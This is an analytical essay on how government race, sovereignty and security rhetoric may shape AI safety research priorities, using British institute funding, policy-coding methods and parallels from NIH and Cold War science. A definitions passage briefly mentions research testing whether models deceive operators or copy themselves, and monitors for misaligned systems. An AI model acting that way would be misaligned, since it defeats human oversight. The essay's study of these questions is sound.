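# How national policy rhetoric about AI shapes what safety researchers choose to work on

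## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through their own behaviour or through how people use them. Since 2023, Britain, the United States and other countries have set up public institutes to test advanced AI systems and support some of this research. Over the same period, ministers have described AI as a race to win, a capability to own domestically and a threat to national security. It is not obvious whether these descriptions change what researchers study.

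A recent British case shows the difficulty. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) tied the new name to weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Five months later the institute launched a fund for alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025) put the sum at over £15 million. Alignment is about as central to AI safety as any research topic, so a government turning away from safety would be unlikely to fund it. The research may have continued unchanged under the new name. Alignment may have gained because ministers could now present it as a matter of security.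 Or the fund may have been coming regardless of the name.

### What safety research includes

Alignment research deals with what a system is trying to do. A company trains a model by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, and the model may learn something the company did not want, such as pleasing whoever grades it instead of being right. Researchers look for such mismatches and for training methods that correct them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments initiated at a summit in Britain in 2023, defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. It adds that these humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Which of them is chosen matters for a debate about national rivalry, because a model that faithfully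 serves a developer rushing to beat a foreign competitor is aligned with that developer and possibly with nobody else.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two official definitions that differ in how severe the loss must be. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". One company's inability to switch off one model would arguably meet the European definition. Researchers who work on loss of control test whether models can deceive their operators, copy themselves or adapt to attempts to intervene.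 They also build monitors and restrictions designed to work even if alignment has failed.

Misuse research concerns people who use AI to do harm, for example through cyberattacks, weapons or fraud. In an uplift study, a common experiment in this field, researchers give one group access to a model and another group only the internet, set both the same task, and compare the results.

Many researchers count social harms such as bias, discrimination, misinformation and manipulation as safety problems, but some do not, and this disagreement is part of the dispute over names. The UK government originally counted them. Its plan, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), lists biased outputs and damage to democracy among the institute's evaluation priorities, alongside misuse, loss of control and the strength of technical safeguards. The plan also states, "Both AI safety and security are in scope."

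Of the two words, "security" varies more in meaning. For engineers it means resistance to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or the theft of a model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for that field, uses a wider definition that includes testing whether models make cyberattacks easier and using security techniques to contain AI agents that may be malicious. It also notes that some recent usage extends the term to AI's role in national security strategy. So a researcher who builds a sandbox to hold a disobedient agent can accurately call the work either loss-of-control research or AI security.

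### Who pays for it

Governments, philanthropies and AI companies fund safety research in very unequal amounts. DSIT, the British department for science and technology, planned £66 million for the British institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. HM Treasury added £120 million in October 2026 (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

The largest philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, several times the British institute's planned annual budget. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey whose figures are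 often best guesses, ranks the OpenAI Foundation second for 2026, with an expected $250 million. That foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it is not clearly separate from the company.

Companies mostly fund safety research by employing people to do it. Olson (2026) roughly estimated in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, that the people who focus on safety at such companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Companies also put money into public schemes. The British alignment fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). A grant from a government institute may therefore include money from a company.

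The effect of official language on the whole field will be modest if it influences only government-funded researchers, but could be much larger if it also influences philanthropists and companies.

### Race, sovereignty and security framing

A framing is a way of describing a subject that makes some responses seem natural and others irrelevant. Race framing describes AI as a contest between countries in which being first matters most. Kyle used it in DSIT's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written statement to Parliament that called on democratic countries to "maintain our leadership in AI" so that their people would be "the first to benefit".

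Sovereignty framing describes AI as something a country must own or control at home to avoid depending on others. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said in HM Treasury's October 2026 announcement, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas."

Security framing describes AI risks as national security and criminal threats. For example, when the UK government announced the British institute's new name, it made protection against these threats a founding principle of its approach to responsible AI.

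These framings would probably pull research in different directions. Security language would be likely to favour research on misuse over research on bias, while sovereignty language would be likely to direct money to domestic chips and companies, leaving safety research with whatever share ministers set aside. The effect of race language is less clear, because a government in a hurry may see slow testing as an obstacle, but it may also decide that nobody will buy a system they cannot trust. The UK government made the second argument for its alignment fund, which it said would help to maintain "Britain's competitive edge".

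Politicians rarely keep to one framing, and single words are a poor guide to which one they are using. Narayan moved directly from foreign technology to national security. Michelle Donelan, the minister who introduced the British institute in 2023, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The phrase comes from the space race, but Donelan used it to mean that the release had surprised everyone, without implying a rival.

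### The chain of influence

If rhetoric does affect what researchers work on, it most likely does so in several steps. A government publishes a strategy or a minister gives a speech. Officials then rewrite a public institute's mandate, the official statement of what it should work on. The new mandate shapes a budget or a call for grant applications. Universities, companies and non-profit laboratories adjust their priorities to the available funding, and a researcher in one of them picks a different problem.

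Any of these links can fail. A speech may never change a mandate because the speaker was addressing another audience. Fortune (2025) set the British renaming beside American warnings against being risk-averse about AI, which suggests the new name may have been meant more for Washington than for the institute's staff. A body's name can also change while its task stays the same. The British body was the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce before it became a safety institute, and the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* (2023) judged that its purpose had been the same throughout.

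The institute's mandate is less closely tied to its funding than it looks. DSIT's spending plan gives the institute one figure for each year and does not divide it by topic, so ministers can remove a subject from the mandate without changing the total. The subject may also be funded elsewhere. In the written statement on the renaming, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), Kyle said that the department was dealing with bias in other places, and named a scheme called the fairness innovation challenge.

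Grant calls can be broad enough that employers don't need to change their research. When the UK government invited researchers on "AI security threats" to apply to a £5 million programme, its examples included protecting critical systems from failure. A laboratory that had always studied reliability could apply without changing an experiment. AI companies can ignore both the calls and the rhetoric behind them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Companies may even influence the institute instead, since its need for access gives it a reason to study what they are willing to show it.

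Finally, researchers can leave government institutes. Geoffrey Irving was the British institute's chief scientist in July 2025, and a year later he was leading Resolution, a new alignment research organisation with $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Whatever his reasons, a scientist who can raise that much money elsewhere does not have to work within a government's mandate.

An effect could fade quickly across the four links between the document and the researcher. If each link passed on half of a change in emphasis (an invented figure), one sixteenth of it would reach the researcher. But rhetoric can also reach researchers more directly. A doctoral student may hear a speech and guess where the jobs will be, long before any official has rewritten anything.

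### Relabelling, redirection and displacement

Suppose an institute has ten researchers. Six study whether models deceive the people who oversee them, and four measure bias in what models write. The government adds "security" to the institute's name and takes bias out of its mandate. The six continue the same experiments but now call a deceptive model an "insider threat", which is relabelling. Two of the bias researchers move to a different question, whether models help fraudsters, which is redirection. Their move also contributes to displacement, in which the bias programme shrinks from four people to two and loses its place in the mandate while fraud research gains.

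Redirection and displacement often occur together, as they do here, but one can occur without the other. If the government had used new money to hire two fraud specialists and left the bias team alone, fraud research would have grown without either.

The example also shows how a careless count misleads. A search of the institute's papers for security vocabulary would suggest that eight of the ten researchers had changed what they study, when only two had. The research on deception, which belongs to alignment and loss of control, has lost nothing, and the new vocabulary may help it get funding in the future.

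### What would count as evidence

To show that rhetoric changed research, one has to find a change in staff, money, experiments or questions, not merely in titles. The change has to come after the rhetoric, but this test rules out less than it seems to. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 events in the field between 2005 and June 2026, indicates that money and research attention rarely coincide and that one tends to follow the other by years. A programme that opens a few months after a minister's speech was probably in preparation before it, while a real effect might not appear until the minister has left office.

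The change should also be absent, or at least smaller, where the rhetoric stayed the same. Bias is a useful test. The British institute's decision to exclude it looks like a direct result of security framing, and specialists read it that way at the time, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* (2025). Yet Bengio and colleagues, who kept "safety" in their report's title, also dropped bias from the 2026 edition, along with privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. They say they wanted to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI and to complement other bodies, including a United Nations panel. Some of the British institute's narrowing might therefore have happened under any name. The comparison is imperfect because the institute supplies part of that report's secretariat.

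The last requirement is that nothing else explains the change better, and there are strong rival explanations. Ministers' talk of national security could lead to more research on AI-assisted hacking, but so could the hacking itself. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Philanthropy is an obvious alternative explanation for growth in alignment research. Coefficient Giving attributes its expansion to rapid progress in AI, rising revenue at AI companies and an expected wave of new donations, and does not mention government language. If alignment research grew after Britain renamed its institute, philanthropic money is a more likely cause than the new name, unless the growth is mainly among researchers who depend on the British government.

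## How race, sovereignty and security language appears in government documents

To find out whether official language changes research, researchers first have to measure the language. They choose a set of documents, decide what counts as an instance of each frame, and count the instances by year or country.

### Measuring a frame

Researchers often study national AI strategies because many governments publish one, but no collection is complete. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026), which compares strategies published since 2017, leaves out 11 that were not in English, and another 30 were still in progress during data collection. Strategies also tend to promise more than governments can soon deliver. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), an analysis of documents from thirteen African countries and the African Union, calls this "abundance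 bias" and warns that public framing does not necessarily reflect what a government implements.

In hand coding, a reader works through each document with a codebook, which lists the frames and gives rules for recognising them. In keyword coding, a program counts chosen words. A reader can spot a race frame in a sentence that never uses the word "race", while a program can cover thousands of documents and applies the same rule every time.

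*AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), a study of strategies from the Gulf monarchies, combines a codebook with a keyword measure called TF-IDF, which multiplies how often a word appears in one document by how rare it is across the whole set. The study calculates rarity as the number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. In a set of six strategies, a word that appears in all six, such as "intelligence", would get a weight of one, and a word that appears in only one would get a weight of six. "Sovereignty" might therefore stand out if few of the strategies use it.

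Translation is another problem. The Gulf researchers had Arabic documents translated into English and then back again as a check, but that cannot add a distinction the original language doesn't make. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) explains that Chinese uses one root, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The British institute's old and new names could therefore be identical in a literal Chinese translation.

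"Sovereignty" is ambiguous even in English. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes four senses in which states use it: control over what crosses the border, authority within the country, freedom from outside interference, and legal recognition by other states. The term can also overlap with race language, as when Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy presents domestic infrastructure as the way to "ensure that Canada stays competitive".

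### Coding the AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race", is the clearest official example of race framing. Suppose two coders read five statements in its introduction and assign one frame to each. The coders and their choices are invented.

| Statement in the plan | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" | Race | Race |
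| Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set standards and reap "economic and military benefits" | Race | Security |
| America won the space race, and it and its allies must "win this race" | Race | Race |
| American AI should be the worldwide "gold standard", and allies should build on it | Race | Sovereignty |
| America must stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing its technology | Security | Security |

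A reads the second statement as describing a contest with a winner, while B reads it as an appeal to military strength. B's reading is defensible if the codebook counts any appeal to national security as security framing, but wrong if it counts only descriptions of AI risks as threats, because a military benefit is not a risk.

The fourth statement is harder to classify. B notices that it requires the technology to be American, which sounds like sovereignty framing. But sovereignty framing is about avoiding dependence on other countries, and here the White House wants other countries to depend on America. A British minister could quote the same statement as a reason to build AI at home.

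The coders agree on three of the five statements, or 60%. Given how often each of them uses each label, they would agree on 40% by chance. Their agreement therefore covers 20 of the 60 percentage points available beyond chance, which gives a score of 0.33 on a common measure called Cohen's kappa. Most researchers would consider that too low to rely on, though five statements are far too few for a real test. Because they disagree on the other two statements, A would report race framing in 80% of the statements and B in 40%.

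A keyword search produces different errors. "Race" appears four times in the plan's first paragraph, but one of these refers to the space race, and a search for the word would miss the sentence about the largest ecosystem. The government's web page for the plan, *AI Action Plan*, repeats that sentence with "security benefits" in place of "military benefits", so a search for "security" would find it on the web page but not in the plan.

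Some passages contain two frames. In a quotation at the front of the plan, President Trump says that competitors are racing to exploit AI and calls American dominance "a national security imperative". A coder allowed only one label would have to leave out either the race or the security frame. The plan also justifies research into how models work partly by citing the models' use in defence, which one coder might label security and another might not label at all. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI policy, lists its thematic tags for the plan as awaiting a second editor's review.

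More detailed codebooks may help. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) criticizes inconsistent definitions in studies of political metaphor and offers a standard set of 49 frames, developed from an initial coding of 685 metaphors. Finer categories would distinguish references to the space race from references to an arms race, but they would also give coders more ways to disagree.

### What the counts have found

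*Mainframes* (2020), a study by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, counted race language in more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by Reuters, the website Defense One and the magazine Foreign Affairs. The researchers looked for descriptions of AI as a competition between countries or companies, such as "arms race", "Cold War" or "battle for talent". They then classified each use by whether it was meant to motivate a change, explain the state of the world or criticise the competition framing itself.

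The number of articles with the competition frame grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, so much of the apparent rise in race talk was a rise in talk about AI generally. Most articles used the frame to explain, although using it to motivate or criticize became more common over time. The Americans who most often used it to motivate came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department, while those abroad came most often from the French and Russian governments.

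These were news articles, so they show what journalists wrote and whom they quoted, but are only indirect evidence of what governments put in their documents. CSET's scheme also counts "Sputnik moment" as competition, so it might well have included Donelan's remark about ChatGPT, even though the remark implied no rival.

In CSET's follow-up, *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four frames: competition, killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. Competition was the most common. Only the killer-robot frame is close to safety researchers' concerns, so the result cannot show whether race language crowded out discussion of safety.

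*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) found national security among the objectives of 45% of national AI strategies and international collaboration among those of 65%. Security was most prominent in strategies from the United States, China and countries aligned with them. However, a listed objective doesn't always show how a government frames AI. A government may list national security because it wants AI for its army, without describing AI as a threat.

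*Policy Convergence and Divergence* also reports that human rights, diversity and inclusion have been persistently scarce in national strategies. If so, the security language of 2025 may have ended a commitment that was already weak, which matters for the dispute over bias research.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) reports relatively little large-scale research on AI discourse, partly because AI has only recently come to wide public attention. Existing studies are better evidence of intentions than of results. Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) found that national strategies rely on rhetorical devices such as a grand legacy and international competition, and argued that such narratives help bring particular versions of AI into being. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review that discusses their work, accepts that strategies direct institutions towards some priorities and make some risks more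 visible, but concludes that more evidence is needed of their effects in practice.

### Race language as an argument against regulation

Critics of race language focus more on what people use it for than on how often it appears. *US-China AI Race* (2023), from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, argues that industry and national security figures use the race to resist regulation. When Mark Zuckerberg appeared before Congress in 2018, a photographer captured notes saying that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper that presented several competition bills as national security problems. Twelve former senior defence officials then signed a similar letter, and Politico found that all of them had ties to organisations linked to or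 funded by large technology companies.

This is good evidence of a lobbying tactic, but weaker evidence that it works. AI Now itself points out that President Biden's 2021 order on competition rejected the argument, and that China was becoming stricter with its own technology companies at the time. The cases also concern antitrust and privacy law, not AI testing.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. This belief assumes that a technological lead will last, that regulation substantially slows innovation, and that the speed gained by giving up oversight improves national security overall. Abiri disputes all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, clear rules can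 attract investment by reducing uncertainty, and weaker oversight makes it easier for hostile groups to obtain dangerous capabilities.

The first point is the strongest, because it challenges the race on its own terms. The second depends heavily on research into environmental regulation, which may not carry over to AI. Abiri also mentions a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Congress considered in 2025 but did not enact. Supporters of the ban warned that America would lose the race to China without it.

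The Action Plan officially links the AI race to deregulation, stating that American companies "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" to maintain leadership in AI. Deregulation could affect research indirectly, since a law that requires companies to test their models creates work for people who know how to test them.

Race language can also justify new restrictions. The same plan calls for stricter enforcement of export controls on advanced chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the origins of the controls that the Biden administration introduced in October 2022. Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford and worked at CSET, was among the people involved. The people who use race language and the people concerned about AI safety therefore overlap.

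### Security and exceptional measures

Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), holds that an issue becomes a security matter when someone presents it as a threat to the survival of something valued, such as a state, and the relevant audience accepts that it justifies exceptional measures. Governments can then do things that ordinary politics would not allow. The threat may be real. A minister may still have to persuade people that a deadly epidemic justifies closing the borders.

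By this standard, adding "security" to an institute's name is at most an attempt at securitization. Research grants and new budget lines are ordinary measures. Secret research or an exemption from normal safety rules would be better evidence that the attempt had succeeded.

Guo and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that the theory explains how AI reached the top of the political agenda but not what officials then do with it. They analysed policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. A program recorded which terms appeared together within a moving window of 15 words or phrases. It then scored each pair by how much more often they appeared together than chance would predict, where zero means no more often than chance and one means always together.

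In the European texts, the closest neighbour of "safety" was "health" (0.517), and in the American texts it was "robustness" (0.383). In the Chinese texts, the closest neighbour of *anquan* was "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words to mean different things. If so, an official call for "safety" research might lead to product certification in Brussels and reliability engineering in Washington.

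Their evidence fits some of their predictions better than others. They expected the American texts to link "safety" with "harm" and "bias" as well, but neither word is among the five closest neighbours of "safety". The American documents include Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded in January 2025, so the results partly describe language that the present administration has rejected.

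Khlaaf and Myers West, two researchers at AI Now, fear that lower safety standards are becoming one of the exceptional measures. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) begins with the risk threshold, the level of risk above which someone must act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped establish such thresholds for nuclear power during the Cold War. He proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, and thought that society, not engineers, should decide how much risk was acceptable.

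Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations now make that decision themselves and use a supposed arms race to justify accepting more risk. They say these groups have also borrowed engineering terms such as "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and removed much of their meaning. They warn that this could make military systems less reliable and easier for an enemy to exploit.

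The comparison with Starr is effective because it shows that a country can keep strict standards during an arms race. But nobody has yet agreed on risk thresholds for AI, so Khlaaf and Myers West are warning that AI may escape the standards that apply to other military technology. They do not show that an existing AI standard has fallen. Their argument also makes it harder to count gains and losses for safety, because they object to the field treating "safety" as almost a synonym for alignment. They might not count more alignment research done in the name of security as a gain.

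### If the race is real

Many politicians and analysts reply that the rivalry is real, however lobbyists use it. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the contest between China and the United States "the defining technological rivalry of a generation". Dmitri Alperovitch, the founder of another think tank, predicted at a congressional hearing that the country with the best models and infrastructure would probably win both the AI race and the century, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*.

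Scholars tend to use the term "arms race" more selectively than governments do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. These works mostly reject the term as a description of AI as a whole, because AI has so many civilian uses, but accept that military AI could involve an arms race.

If the rivalry is real, falling behind could itself create safety risks. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of strategic competition, assumes that countries without control of their own AI risk a disadvantage and have to accept foreign supply chains. Such countries would also have little say in how foreign developers train and test the models they use. A country with a rival close behind might also feel unable to delay a dangerous system, which it could do if it had a comfortable lead.

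A model by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz describes, gives this last point some support. In the model, the danger is particularly high when competitors are closely matched, and investment in safety can sometimes increase risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz also reviews, concludes from Soviet spying on the atomic bomb project that even with wartime secrecy, rivals would stay so close behind that the leader would have little time for safety work. He therefore rejects plans to leave that work until powerful AI is nearly ready.

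The case for racing safely depends on whether a lead lasts and whether the leader would use it to improve safety. Abiri's figures are evidence against a lasting lead, and being ahead doesn't guarantee that the leader would prioritize safety. Even if both conditions held, companies could still exaggerate the race to avoid rules they dislike.

### The summits and the network

Names are the easiest political language to track. Britain held the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and called it the AI Safety Summit. The AI Seoul Summit followed in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The Geneva AI Summit is next, on 21 and 22 June 2027. Swissinfo (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 meeting.

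The AI summits dropped "safety" from their title after the first one but did not replace it with "race" or "security". The summits still cover safety. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement by the Swiss communications office, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and lists safe use among the aims. The host changes each time, so the titles partly reflect what each host wanted to promote.

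The international network of safety institutes is a better test because its membership stayed the same. Institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Union launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aimed to advance AI safety. In December 2025 the UK government announced that the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

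Officially, the new name reflected the network's evolving priorities and would help the science of measurement keep pace with the technology. This explains why "measurement" was added but not why "safety" was removed. The announcement also presented public trust as vital to the adoption of AI, and so to jobs and growth.

The network still uses that name. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members met under it in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, including how to choose benchmarks and make results comparable. They had already been sharing knowledge about evaluation under the old name, so most of the change looks like relabelling. The members from Singapore and Canada still call themselves AI safety institutes.

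## How funding priorities change what scientists study

Economists and sociologists have studied how funding affects research topics for much longer in medicine and physics than in AI safety. Their work covers the later part of the process by which rhetoric shapes research, from a funder's priorities to a scientist's choice of problem.

### The price of a change of direction

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much money it takes to move a scientist to a different topic. It used data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. The NIH runs open competitions, in which scientists propose almost anything they like, and requests for applications, in which it names a topic and sets money aside for it.

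Myers paired every potential applicant with every request, more than 20 million pairs in all, and recorded who applied. Myers measured how close each request was to a scientist's past work with an algorithm that scores two texts as similar when both often use the same rare terms. Myers then calculated the price of a change of direction by dividing how much the chance of applying rises with similarity by how much it rises with money.

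Requests that offer more money attract more applicants, which lowers everyone's chance of winning, so a simple comparison understates how much money matters to scientists. Myers therefore predicted how many others would apply to each request and held that number fixed. In one version of the model, this raised the estimated effect of money by about 70%. A typical variation in similarity still mattered about four times as much as a typical variation in money.

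The main result is that expected funding has to rise fourfold before a scientist will accept a project one standard deviation less similar to past work. An earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the required increase at $1 million a year. In the lecture *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2023) gave the elasticity as about 0.1, so 10% more expected funding changes similarity by about 1%.

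One standard deviation is a small difference between projects. Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. An average next project would be a DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, also in monkeys. A project one standard deviation closer would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine. The team would want four times the expected funding to take the immunodeficiency project instead of the dengue project, though most outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart.

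Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. If a scientist normally has a one in four chance, a targeted call with grants of the usual size would reach the fourfold increase in expected funding only if every applicant won. A small call is therefore likely to attract mostly people who already work on its topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity affected applications roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

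Myers found that the few scientists who changed direction tended to stay with their new topics, and that targeted grants led to at least as many publications as open ones. A small call for proposals could therefore have a lasting effect on a field with few researchers, even if it persuades only a handful to switch.

The estimate may not carry over well to AI safety. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, while a machine-learning researcher can often change topics and keep using the same computers. NIH staff also told Myers that they used requests to fill gaps where the agency had no active grants. If scientists were avoiding those topics for other reasons, the estimate would overstate the cost of switching.

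Myers also describes how political requests reach scientists. Members of Congress regularly use the NIH's budget bills to ask for research on particular diseases, and Hegde and Sampat (2015) found that these diseases often appear in grants awarded through targeted calls. But NIH staff rarely write a call around a single topic. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress asked for work on Zika, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a call that also covered drug-resistant bacteria and other emerging viruses.

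### Adapting the proposal or the research

An algorithm that compares texts cannot easily distinguish scientists who have changed topic from those who have only changed vocabulary. Interviews can help, because researchers sometimes admit that they changed only their wording.

For *The art of getting funded*, Laudel interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities, where shrinking budgets had made them more dependent on outside money. The physicists had developed strategies for choosing funders and adapting their research, which differed between the two countries. A companion study, *The 'Quality Myth'*, drew on interviews with 45 physicists in Germany and 21 in Australia, and found that their strategies had only limited success, partly because money tended to go to people who already had plenty of it.

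Laudel (2023), in *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, sorts them into four groups. Researchers try to change the resources around them, find new ways to acquire money, use what they have differently, or adapt the content of their research. Only the last plainly redirects research, though Laudel argues that all four affect its content in some way.

Gläser and Laudel (2016) reviewed the wider literature in *Governing Science* and found that relabelling, which they call "window dressing", plays an important role in grant applications. But they also concluded that funders' priorities do change what researchers study, moving them towards mainstream, applied and low-risk topics, partly because researchers anticipate what reviewers will accept. *The Way We Ask for Money* (Serrano Velarde, 2018) cites similar evidence that competition leads researchers to fit their agendas to funding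 programmes. This redirection is hard to detect because a researcher who drops an idea before writing a proposal leaves no rejected application to count.

Grants can also keep researchers on their existing topics. According to Gläser and Laudel, reviewers favour proposals that build on an applicant's past work, so researchers sometimes have to "bootleg" money for a new topic from a grant for an old one. A grant's title can therefore hide a change of topic, as well as suggest a change when a researcher has only relabelled old work.

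The evidence on how funding changes research topics is limited. Gläser and Laudel found only a few studies that tried to identify changes of topic, and these relied mostly on researchers' own accounts. Scientists who value their independence may understate how much funding influences their choice of topic, and those who resent their funders may exaggerate it.

### Military money and Cold War physics

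Historians have had a similar argument about American physics after the Second World War. In 1987 Paul Forman argued that military money had redirected the discipline, and in 1990 Daniel Kevles replied that the money had not distorted it.

Forman's evidence included budgets and the history of quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser. According to his figures, reproduced in Kaiser's *Cold War Classroom* (2020), the military supplied 96% of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954. Wang's *The politics of big science in the Cold War* summarises Forman's argument that physicists who thought they were doing basic research on military money had only "the illusion of autonomy".

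Kevles studied physicists' relations with the American state between 1945 and 1956. He accepted that physics had become part of the national security system, but saw this as a diversification of the field that most physicists welcomed, especially after the Korean War began.

The two positions are partly compatible. Physicists could have changed topic because of the money and still been happy with their work, or taken the navy's money and studied what they would have studied anyway. According to Physics Today's *Cold War science*, half of the Office of Naval Research's spending went to nonmilitary research, mostly at universities. Forman's 98% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much physics served a military purpose.

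Forman's case is stronger for new institutions and new fields. *Science policy and the Cold War* (Understanding Society, 2017), which discusses a history by Stuart Leslie, describes how the armed forces set up entire laboratories under university management, including one at MIT for air defence and one at Stanford for electronic countermeasures. Physics Today describes Benjamin Wilson's 2015 argument that nonlinear optics grew out of the prospect of shooting down missiles with lasers. Military money could have had these effects without changing anyone's mind, by paying for posts that would not otherwise have existed.

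The claim that physicists neglected fundamental problems to work on devices is weaker. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) tests it in quantum electronics and quantum optics, which the claim's supporters treated as prime examples. The physicists' papers show that the same people worked on military devices and fundamental questions at the same time. This is good evidence against a simple trade-off within one career, but it cannot show what the discipline as a whole would have studied after the war without the military, since nobody can observe that.

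Wang adds a case from after 1957, a period Forman and Kevles mostly left out. In April 1957, Stanford physicists asked the government for a two-mile particle accelerator, estimated to cost $78 million to build. They offered little justification beyond its value to high-energy physics. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik that October, and in 1959 President Eisenhower announced that he would ask Congress for $100 million to build the machine, as a demonstration of American determination to excel in science.

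Here race language changed the official reason for the project and helped get it approved, while the physics stayed much the same. The Stanford group was fortunate that the accelerator it already wanted also served national prestige. A group of midwestern universities wanted an accelerator too, but James Fisk, who reviewed the proposals for the White House, judged that group's design more speculative and recommended Stanford's.

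### Biodefence after 2001

The expansion of American biodefence research is a closer parallel to security framing in AI, because the government reclassified part of an existing science as national security. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress sharply increased spending on research into biological weapons. Much of the money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the NIH. Its biodefence budget rose from $42 million in 2001 to $1.16 billion in 2003 and $1.66 billion in 2005, according to NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005).

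In March 2005 more than 750 microbiologists protested to the NIH's director that there had been "a massive efflux of funding, institutions, and investigators" from other areas of microbiology (Altman, Bassler and colleagues, 2005, *An Open Letter to Elias Zerhouni*). The letter gives counts of NIAID grants in two periods, and the last column below adjusts them for the periods' different lengths.

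| Subject of grants | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change in total | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority bioweapons agents | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Model microorganisms outside biodefence | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |
| Disease-causing microorganisms outside biodefence | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |

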